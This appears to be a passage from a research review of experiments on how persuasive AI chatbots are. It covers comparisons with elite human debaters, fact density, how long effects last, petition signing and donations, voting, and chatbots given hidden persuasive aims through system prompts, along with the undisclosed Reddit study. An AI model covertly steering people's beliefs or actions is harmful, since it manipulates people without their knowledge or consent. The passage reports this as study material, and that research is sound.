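The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. The median conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words, while the video lasted a minute at most. But an advertisement doesn't require its viewer to take part.

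A second experiment, in November 2025, dropped the advertisements and compared four newer models with a control group. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds on the minimum wage, 16.7 in every hundred, followed by GPT-5 (14.5), Gemini 3 (13.6) and Grok 4 (10.7). The order was the same on immigration, though those estimates were much less precise. All four had larger effects when arguing for the liberal side. Because participants' existing views determined which side the chatbot took, this difference could come from the models, the arguments or the people who held each view.

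### Chatbots against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues, in experiments published in 2026, went furthest in looking for people who could match an AI. Besides members of the public, they recruited the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. In a later experiment, they added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All of them typed in the same chat window as the AI.

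| Persuaders | Number | Effect over a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, researched them for an average of eight paid hours, and could win a bonus for each conversation and up to £1,000 for finishing first. The AI models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o, had only their written instructions.

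An average could hide a few people who were better than the AI, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9 in this analysis. The method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, because a few conversations are a noisy measure of skill, and this could conceal an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to beat the AI by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

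Next, the researchers tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with software that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The software also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). In the analysis of both rounds, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

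Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages closed the gap, cutting its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced an average of 294 words in less than a second. The researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged about the same length as the debaters'. So the AI needed its speed and length to beat the best human persuaders. The slowed AI still had one advantage, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7.

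The unrestricted version is the relevant one for estimating how much a real chatbot might persuade people, because a campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down. The restricted version helps explain the result. It suggests that the AI doesn't need to understand people more deeply than the debaters do, or be better at choosing which argument to use.

The chat format probably also favored the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, although staff who send text messages for a campaign can do both. Canvassers, who normally talk to people face to face at their doors, had to type instead. Every persuader was a stranger. We therefore can't tell from these results whether an AI would be more persuasive than a friend, or than a canvasser in person.

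### Is it the amount of information?

The leading explanation for these results is that chatbots persuade by quickly giving people a lot of information that seems relevant to the question. *Levers* used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 with other instructions. Across all the randomized conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

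The slowed AI is stronger evidence because the researchers changed how much the model could write. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for making them feel understood and being enjoyable to talk to. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human conversations with the same number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasion.

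Taking away the facts can also weaken the effect. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4, and removing facts was the only change that made a substantial difference. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that banning facts and evidence reduced Poilievre's gain from 9.8 votes per hundred people to about 3. The ban did not significantly change Carney's gain or either candidate's gain in Poland.

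Chen and colleagues point out that making a model argue without facts may make it worse at conversation in general, and that people in this kind of test may be reacting to that rather than to the missing facts. Someone who asks how much a policy will cost and gets a vague answer could reasonably lose patience with the chatbot.

Their own results are the main evidence against the information account. They gave their chatbots the instructions to use facts that had worked best in the *Levers* study, including for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 people in every hundred to 12.7. GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0, although that estimate is much less precise. Every model did cite more sources and numbers with the instructions than without them.

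To look for another explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. People moved no further when the chatbot cited more sources and numbers. They moved further when it suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 often did when it had no instructions about facts. They moved less when it challenged what they had written. These are only correlations, and people's responses could easily have influenced which strategies the chatbot used. For example, it may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has started to agree, and to argue with someone who hasn't.

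More information may also not always be better. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the chatbot with replies about half as long reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as the full version. The sample size was planned to detect a halving of the effect, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of a quarter. In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons also reduced belief, without any conversation. These results suggest that a few facts addressing a person's specific reasons for a specific belief may produce most of the effect.

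The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or some other skill may have made up for having fewer.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found little gain from interaction. They also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The tailoring result hardly conflicts with the *Levers* study, where personal information added only 0.43 points. With the spread of ratings assumed in the rent-cap example, an experiment would need about 9,000 people in each group to detect a gain that small reliably.

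The disagreement about conversation is harder to explain by sample size, because several hundred people per group would be enough to detect a gain of 3 points. The *Levers* conversations may have contained far more facts than the 200-word message, while Argyle and colleagues' interactive version may have contained few facts that their generic version lacked. That would fit the information account well, but it is a guess until someone counts the claims in both studies.

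A chatbot may also be less persuasive when people distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists over three rounds, and it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

In all these experiments, researchers randomly assigned instructions, speeds or whole models, and the number of claims changed along with length, tone and pace. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was, which suggests that length alone isn't responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why claims would matter. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Researchers could investigate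 by giving people messages of the same length and tone while randomly varying the number and relevance of the facts.

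## How long do the changes last?

Follow-up surveys suggest that most of the effect of a single political conversation with a chatbot fades within about a month, but that a small part can last for most of a year. To measure this, researchers ask the AI group and the control group the same questions again later and compare their answers. Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate one.

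Suppose the researchers in the rent-cap trial write to all 2,000 participants after two months, and 700 people from each group reply. These are the average ratings of those 1,400 people:

| | Before | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 40 | 51 | 47 |
| Control group | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| Difference | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Retention is 3 ÷ 8, or 38%. Using the AI group alone would give 7 ÷ 11, or 64%. The immediate effect was 8 points among these 1,400 people and 9 points among all 2,000. Dividing 3 by 9 would therefore compare two different sets of people and count part of the difference between them as fading.

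### Who comes back

Attrition is a bigger problem in a follow-up than during the first session, because many more people are usually missing.

Reweighting corrects for measured differences between the people who return and those who don't. Suppose half of each experimental group rents and half owns, and after two months the chatbot's effect is 6 points among renters and zero among owners, for an average of 3 points. If 80% of renters but only 40% of owners return, renters make up two-thirds of the second survey, so the measured effect is 4 points. Counting each returning renter as 1.25 people and each returning owner as 2.5 restores the original mix and brings the estimate back to 3 points. This works only if the renters who return resemble the renters who don't, and likewise for owners. Weights based on housing or age can't correct for people staying away because the chatbot failed to convince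 them.

Bounds show how much the missing participants could change the result. Without assumptions about those participants, the bounds are too wide to be useful. If 31% of each group is missing, each group's average on a 0–100 scale could lie anywhere in a 31-point range, and the difference between the groups anywhere in a 62-point range. Lee bounds are much narrower because they trim only the gap between the two groups' return rates. If the rates are equal, nothing is trimmed, but the people who return could still differ between the groups, because a chatbot could put off some skeptics and make an equal number of other people keener to return.

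In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a simpler check. They assumed that people who left before giving a final rating had not changed their views at all. Their main results held up, but fewer than 4% of participants were missing final ratings. With 31% missing, the same assumption would reduce the estimated effect by nearly a third.

### Can an effect grow after the conversation?

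The shortest delay in these follow-ups is two weeks, apart from a few checks at seven to ten days. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The AI conversation raised it, and 14 days later the effect was 102% of its original size. But with 400 people the estimate was imprecise, and the 95% interval for the change between the two surveys runs from a loss of about half the effect to a gain of about half. Humility is also a general disposition, which may not fade the way an opinion on a policy does.

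*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments grew over two weeks. Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, on a scale from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, the participant spent five minutes discussing the situation with a chatbot that tried to change the rating. After the other four, the participant chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the situation again, and 47 people did so once more about two weeks later.

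| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved further in the two weeks after the conversation, by 0.23 points towards strictness and 0.17 towards leniency, but neither change was statistically significant. The claim that the effect strengthened is based on larger standardized effect sizes at the second measurement, without a test of the difference between the two measurements. Ratings after the neutral chat also fell by 0.17 points over the same two weeks, so there is no sign that the chatbot's effect towards leniency grew. Its effect towards strictness may have grown, but 26 people are too few to tell.

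The design better supports the claim that the effect lasted, although there is a rival explanation. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Because of errors in the first rating, high ratings would tend to fall and low ones to rise anyway, which could look like persuasion, as in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. The flat average after the neutral chats doesn't rule this out, because those situations included both high and low first ratings, so the falls and rises could have cancelled out. A better comparison would look separately at the neutral-chat situations first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation.

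They also suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. Their experiment had no human persuader, so it can't test this.

### From one month to four

After a month, the political effects had shrunk by more than half. In the *Levers* study, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. In the American election study by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained at the follow-up. If effects fade at this rate, a conversation in the last week before a vote would help a campaign more than the same conversation a month earlier.

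The best-known claim of a lasting effect comes from the DebunkBot study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) randomly assigned people who believed a conspiracy theory to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about either that theory or an unrelated topic. Talking about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. The researchers followed up with participants in the first of their two experiments after 10 days and two months. They wrote in the original article, quoted by Nieman Lab, that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

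*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

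In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying summary says the effect "remained 2 months later" but omits the word "undiminished", which allows for some fading. The evidence for durability comes from the people in the first experiment who returned, at most 748.

This still looks more durable than the shift in political opinions. Perhaps someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false has little reason to believe it again, whereas her view on rent caps can change with the next argument she hears. But the experiments also used different models, participants and questions, which might explain the difference. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that later DebunkBot trials suggest another lasting effect, that one conversation may make people less receptive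 to conspiracy theories about future events. Researchers would miss this effect if they only repeated the original question.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found a less stable effect when AI was used to correct false beliefs. An AI tutor at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage did, but most of that advantage was gone after two months. Both groups were still ahead of a neutral control group. One explanation is that the tutor made its corrections easy to follow without making people think them through. Ordinary fading could also explain much of the lost advantage. If one method moves people 12 points and another 8, and both effects halve, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2 even though both effects faded at the same rate.

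A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for 18 weeks. It used GPT-3.5 to try to change their views on free trade and legal kidney markets with utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments. Most of the changes remained after one week. After seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect on their own, but the effect of all four types combined was still detectable at 18 weeks. Both results can hold because an effect too small to detect in each group can be detectable when the groups are combined. They therefore don't establish that the effects of narrative arguments last longer than those of the other types.

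People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. People may therefore keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, although being persuaded could also make a conversation more memorable. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons because the thesis's abstract mentions no control group, and news over the 18 weeks could easily have shifted views on free trade.

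### The longest follow-up

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments with human and AI persuaders. In the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69% of the participants, rated the policies they had discussed once more. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, and five months since those in the third, which involved professional canvassers. The table gives the effects in points, with the immediate effects calculated from the same conversations as the later ones:

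| Comparison | Right after | 5–10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI against a neutral chat | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders against a neutral chat | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI against human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About 14% of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained, though the interval for the later effect corresponds to anything from 3% to 26% of the original. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but it may not have been zero, because its interval extends to 1.9 points.

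The AI's lead over the human persuaders is the most precise of the three later estimates, probably because the neutral group was small. The first two experiments included 1,547 neutral conversations, compared with 6,489 for the unrestricted AI and about 4,200 for the human persuaders. People who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead remained under both reweighting and bounds. The 1.9-point effect over the neutral chat is less secure, since its interval starts at 0.4.

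Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to think the AI's effect might fade faster than the human persuaders'. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to think of objections, and attitudes formed with less scrutiny tend to fade sooner. They found no sign of faster fading, since 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. But these percentages are too uncertain to show that the AI's effect lasts longer.

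### Fast loss, then slow

If 42% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.02% (0.42¹⁰) would remain after ten months. A 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.002 points, far below the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Even after five months, the shortest typical delay in their follow-up, it would be 0.17 points, still below the bottom of their interval.

A constant monthly rate could produce 14% after ten months only if about 82% survived each month. But then 82% would remain after the first month, about twice what the *Levers* study found. A quick early loss followed by a slower one fits both results:

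| Assumption | After 1 month | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% survives each month | 42% | 1.3% | under 0.02% |
| 82% survives each month | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 42% survives the first month, then 88.5% of the remainder each month | 42% | 26% | 14% |

This pattern would arise if the immediate effect combined short-lived and lasting changes. Some people may forget the arguments within days, while others connect them to something they already care about and remember them for months. Part of the immediate effect may also be politeness towards the researchers, which would disappear as soon as the session ended. Once the short-lived changes had faded, the average effect would fall more slowly because most of the remaining changes would be lasting ones.

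The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, though. The *Levers* figures are for GPT-4o on a wide range of issues, while the later study used several newer models on ten policies, in longer conversations. Its effects may have faded less in the first month than those in *Levers*. If less than about 82% of the later study's effects remained after one month, the rate of loss must still have slowed afterward. That much early fading seems likely, but nobody measured it. To find out, researchers would need to survey participants in one experiment after a day, a month and ten months. It would be better to randomly assign different people to each date, since surveying the same people repeatedly might remind them of the conversation.

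### What happens in between

A follow-up ten months later can't show why an effect shrank. A woman persuaded by the chatbot to support rent caps may have forgotten its arguments, or a friend may have changed her mind the next day. News and conversations reach the control group too, so they don't make the comparison unfair. But the result applies to the arguments people happened to hear in those months. The same effect might vanish sooner during a campaign about rent caps, with opponents answering every claim. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of each group to hear counter-arguments soon after the conversation.

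The persuaded woman may also look for more articles in favor of rent caps, or start discussing the policy with an ordinary chatbot. Anything she does because of the first conversation is part of its long-term effect, even if she has long forgotten the arguments. The follow-up measures these consequences as part of the total effect but can't separate them out.

The fading of one conversation's effect also doesn't show what happens when people have many conversations. A second conversation might restore the first one's effect or add to it, or people might tire of the arguments and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call for experiments with repeated conversations, since people who use chatbots regularly may return to a subject long before the first effect has gone.

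## Do people act on the beliefs that changed?

A woman whose support for rent caps rises after a conversation with a chatbot may sign a petition, give money to a tenants' group or vote for a candidate who promises to cap rents, or she may do nothing. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot changes behavior therefore have to measure it separately from beliefs.

An action such as donating part of a bonus is harder to fake than a rating on a slider because it costs the participant money, although someone who wants to please the researchers can still donate a few pence. Manipulators also often want people to act. A scammer, for example, needs the victim to send money, whatever she believes afterwards.

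### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant rated a real petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions covered topics including nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. About four in five participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The others had a neutral chat about a topic such as recycling. Conversations averaged 4.9 exchanges and seven minutes.

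Afterwards, everyone repeated the ratings and could sign the petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, participants could also give the organization part of a bonus and raise more money for it by clicking the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. At the end, they could redirect the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In the second, in March 2026, they chose where to send 25p. The table shows the chatbots' effects compared with the neutral chat:

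| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Share of the bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | +2.3 | not measured |
| Sent the charity money to the petition's organization | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |

The effect on clicking is the least certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. The effects on signing are consistent across petitions and at least as large as those in many earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing. But those earlier experiments differ greatly from one another and from these.

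Because the comparison is with a neutral chat, a leaflet or an email about the petition might have produced some of the same signatures.

### Why signatures and ratings can move separately

If people sign because a chatbot has changed their beliefs, the chatbots that change beliefs most should also collect the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence of this relationship. Their first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive chatbot, combining five models with three kinds of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

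These correlations are too imprecise to rule out a relationship. With 15 versions, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.05 runs from −0.47 to 0.55. With eight strategies, the interval around 0.18 runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Chance differences in signing rates also obscure any real relationship, and the first experiment had only about 430 people per version.

The random assignment of instructions provides better evidence. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a mixture of other persuasive instructions. The effects on signing were nearly the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were again among the best ways to change attitudes, but they had the smallest effect on signing:

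| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the techniques | +23.7 pp |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | +20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | +16.2 pp |

The other four strategies had effects on signing of between 16.2 and 23.7 points. All eight therefore affected signing substantially, whereas their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. Groups that reported learning more also changed their attitudes more, but they were not more likely to sign.

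One reason may be that the chatbots affected different people in different ways. Ratings rose mainly among people who had not supported the petition at first, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Suppose a chatbot moves an opponent of rent caps from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale. She is now only neutral, so she has no reason to sign a petition. Her neighbor started at 7 and can't go any higher, but he signs one after the conversation. The researchers checked whether this ceiling explained their result and found that it did not.

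Political scientists distinguish persuading people who disagree from mobilizing people who already agree. Much of the effect on signing seems to have been mobilization, so a signature after talking with an AI is poor evidence that the AI changed the signer's belief.

The experiments also don't rule out that changed beliefs sometimes lead to action. The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, and some people may have signed because the conversation changed their minds. Even if people whose ratings rose were more likely to sign, that wouldn't show that the change in belief caused them to sign, since someone already warming to the cause might both give a higher rating and sign.

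### What this means for trials that measure only attitudes

A trial that measures only ratings can show whether a chatbot changed what people say they believe, but it is a less reliable guide to which chatbot would get more people to act. Of the eight instructions tested in the *Levers* study, the one to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, yet a campaign that chose its chatbot on that basis might collect fewer signatures than it would with another. The same doubt applies to other comparisons, such as those between models or between conversations and written messages, until researchers repeat them with actions as the outcome.

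An experiment that measures only beliefs can miss an unintended change in behavior. Before the 2022 elections, Cao and Athey (2024) ran a field experiment, without AI, on 14,000 registered American voters. Information about how both parties oversee elections increased trust in the results, but turnout fell, especially among moderate Republicans. The researchers suggest that people who trust an election more may feel less need to vote in it.

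Combining attitudes and behavior in one score can also hide the difference between them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that AI models can be told to persuade. In their first experiment, a chatbot discussed housing policy with 1,992 Americans. The main outcome averaged four attitude ratings and a choice of which of two housing organizations should get $100, scored as 0 or 100.

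The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on this average by 1.81 points. If the warning had changed only the four attitudes, each would have had to differ by about 2.3 points. If it had changed only the donation, about 9 people in every hundred would have had to choose differently. The published average fits either case, or a mixture. The second experiment measured only attitudes and also found a smaller change with a warning, so the warning probably affects what people say they think, but how much it affects their donations is less clear.

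Reviews that combine many experiments can have the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included attitudes, intentions and behavior. The reviewers used the measure from each study that was closest to an actual change in belief or behavior. This choice is sensible, but the pooled average can't predict how many people will act.

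### Giving to charity

Hackenburg and colleagues included real donations in their last experiment comparing AI with human persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm as before, AppcoUK, which had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, could win prizes for performing best, and typed their messages to participants, as in the earlier experiments. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

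After a median of ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity:

| Comparison | Effect on the share of the bonus donated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a neutral chat | +21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against a neutral chat | +6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7 pp | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One percentage point of the bonus is a penny per person, so the AI raised about 21p more from each participant than the neutral chat did. It persuaded 6.0 more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did. Among those who gave, people who had talked with the AI donated 12.9 percentage points more of the bonus than people who had talked with a canvasser. This comparison among donors is less reliable because people chose whether to give, so random assignment doesn't make the donors in each group alike.

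The AI's effect on giving was more than four times the 4.9-point effect in the first petition experiment. But the chatbots in that experiment were trying to get a signature, and the donation was an extra. The causes, models and bonuses also differed.

Participants' own accounts do little to explain why the AI did better than the canvassers. They rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping them plan how to act, even though the researchers had told the AI to focus on what donations achieve. The researchers acknowledge that people who feel convinced may rate their conversation partner highly on everything.

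About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

A small effect could still have remained. In the experiments on political attitudes, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect on giving faded as much, 3 of the 21.3 points would be left. The neutral group had only 341 people to begin with, and even the immediate estimate was uncertain by nearly 5 points in either direction. The follow-up therefore can't show whether effects on giving fade faster than effects on attitudes.

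Fading also matters less for one-time actions. The charity keeps the money from the first session even if the donor would not give again.

### How much do small stakes tell us?

In the first petition experiment, the researchers randomly varied the bonus between £0.50, £1, £2 and £4, which allows a limited test of whether larger sums weaken the effect. The chatbots raised donations by 8p on average across all four groups, and by 12p in the £2 and £4 groups. If those two groups were the same size, 12p is about 4% of their average bonus, close to the 4.9% across all four. The effect didn't disappear as the sums grew, but £4 is a small sum, and the participants had only just received it.

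The experiment's participants had just received a bonus from a researcher, which makes their donations very different from those in ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK's canvassers raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors who had received no such bonus, an average of £36.50 each. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may have a different effect on large or recurring donations, votes and compliance with public health policy.

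Large purchases and medical choices also usually leave more time between persuasion and action than these tests did. The petition and the donation appeared on the screen right after the conversation. A patient persuaded to accept or refuse a vaccine usually has to make or cancel an appointment, and may first talk to a doctor or family. Someone buying a car can compare prices for weeks. During these delays, the effect can fade and other people can change the person's mind.

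The other actions measured in chatbot trials, such as choosing a sponsored book or completing the commitment tasks in Google DeepMind's experiments, also took place within a study. The results are most informative about quick, easy decisions people make during or just after a conversation, such as signing up for a mailing list or making a small online payment, and predicting a vaccination rate from them would be a guess.

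### Intending to vote and voting

The election results of Lin and colleagues are about preferences and intentions, and an answer given minutes after a conversation isn't a vote.

Two experiments tested chatbots meant to inform voters, one measuring intentions to vote and the other reported voting. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), which involved 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned 1,463 Californians to learn about a ballot measure, such as the expansion of rent control, from either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it. The chatbot improved accuracy on detailed questions by 18%, but had no clear effect on whether people said after the election that they had voted. Its estimated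 effect on how they voted was too imprecise to be useful.

These results don't contradict each other, since the second experiment compared two ways of getting the same information. Even what people report after an election can be wrong, because some people who didn't vote say they did. In the United States, researchers can check these reports against public records, which show who voted but not whom they voted for.

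Trials that link persuasion by a large language model to verified turnout or votes are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest one predates ChatGPT. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, found that a reminder from Resistbot, a political chatbot, raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. The message gave polling places and hours to people who already used the chatbot, and didn't try to change their political views.

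Other field experiments suggest that even small increases in turnout are hard to achieve. Kling and Stratmann found that automated calls added three votes per thousand people called in 2014. In Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*, one kind of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points and another by 0.1, too little to distinguish from no effect. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects*, messages from friends raised turnout by an estimated 8.3 points in 2018, but the interval begins at 1.2, and a campaign chatbot doesn't have a friend's relationship with the voter.

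Campaigns are already using persuasive chatbots. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a political group used one to text more than a million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations, according to Deseret News (2026). Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group aimed it at undecided voters to help Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but that doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

About one in a hundred people who received a text had a conversation. Another company reports a similar rate in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. Even if a conversation raised turnout by 10 percentage points, the average effect across everyone texted would be 0.1 points. This average is the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned to receive a text, whether or not they reply. With turnout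 near 50%, an experiment would need about four million people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably.

Researchers could get a more precise answer by waiting until people reply before randomly assigning them to a persuasive chatbot or one that only gives polling hours. With 5,000 people in each group, they could use public records to detect an effect on turnout of about 3 percentage points, or a smaller one if they adjusted for whether each person had voted before. Ballots are secret, so researchers would still have to ask people which candidate they voted for.

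## Can an AI move people who do not know it is trying?

Several randomized trials suggest that an AI can influence people who don't know it is trying to. The clearest evidence comes from shopping, where a chatbot that secretly promoted certain books doubled the rate at which people chose them. Trials of hidden influence on beliefs also report effects, but some are very small or measure change in ways that are hard to interpret. In some trials, telling people about the influence weakens it but doesn't eliminate it.

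### Three things a trial can hide

A person may not know that her conversation partner is an AI. She may know it is an AI, but not that someone has given it an aim, such as selling her a particular book. Or the AI may have no aim and still give her information that favors one side.

To test whether mistaking an AI for a human matters, researchers would give two groups the same messages and tell only one group that an AI wrote them. The Zurich team that posted on Reddit told nobody, so its results can't show whether the secrecy made the messages more persuasive. In the conversations described below, participants knew they were talking to an AI.

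Researchers usually hide a persuasive aim in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation and that its user doesn't see. The comparison group talks to the same chatbot without those instructions. This comparison can't isolate the effect of any slant the chatbot has without the instructions, because both groups would encounter it. To study that slant, researchers have to compare the chatbot's account of a subject with one from another source, such as an encyclopedia.

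A fully detailed consent form would reveal the AI's hidden aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a trial of hidden aims, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) told participants that they would talk to an AI and that some details of the study would be withheld until the end. After the conversation, they asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, then revealed its aim and asked whether that aim was morally wrong.

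A debrief of this kind doesn't necessarily undo the influence. In experiments with slanted writing tools, explaining the slant afterwards did not stop people's attitudes from shifting, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

### Books with a hidden sponsor

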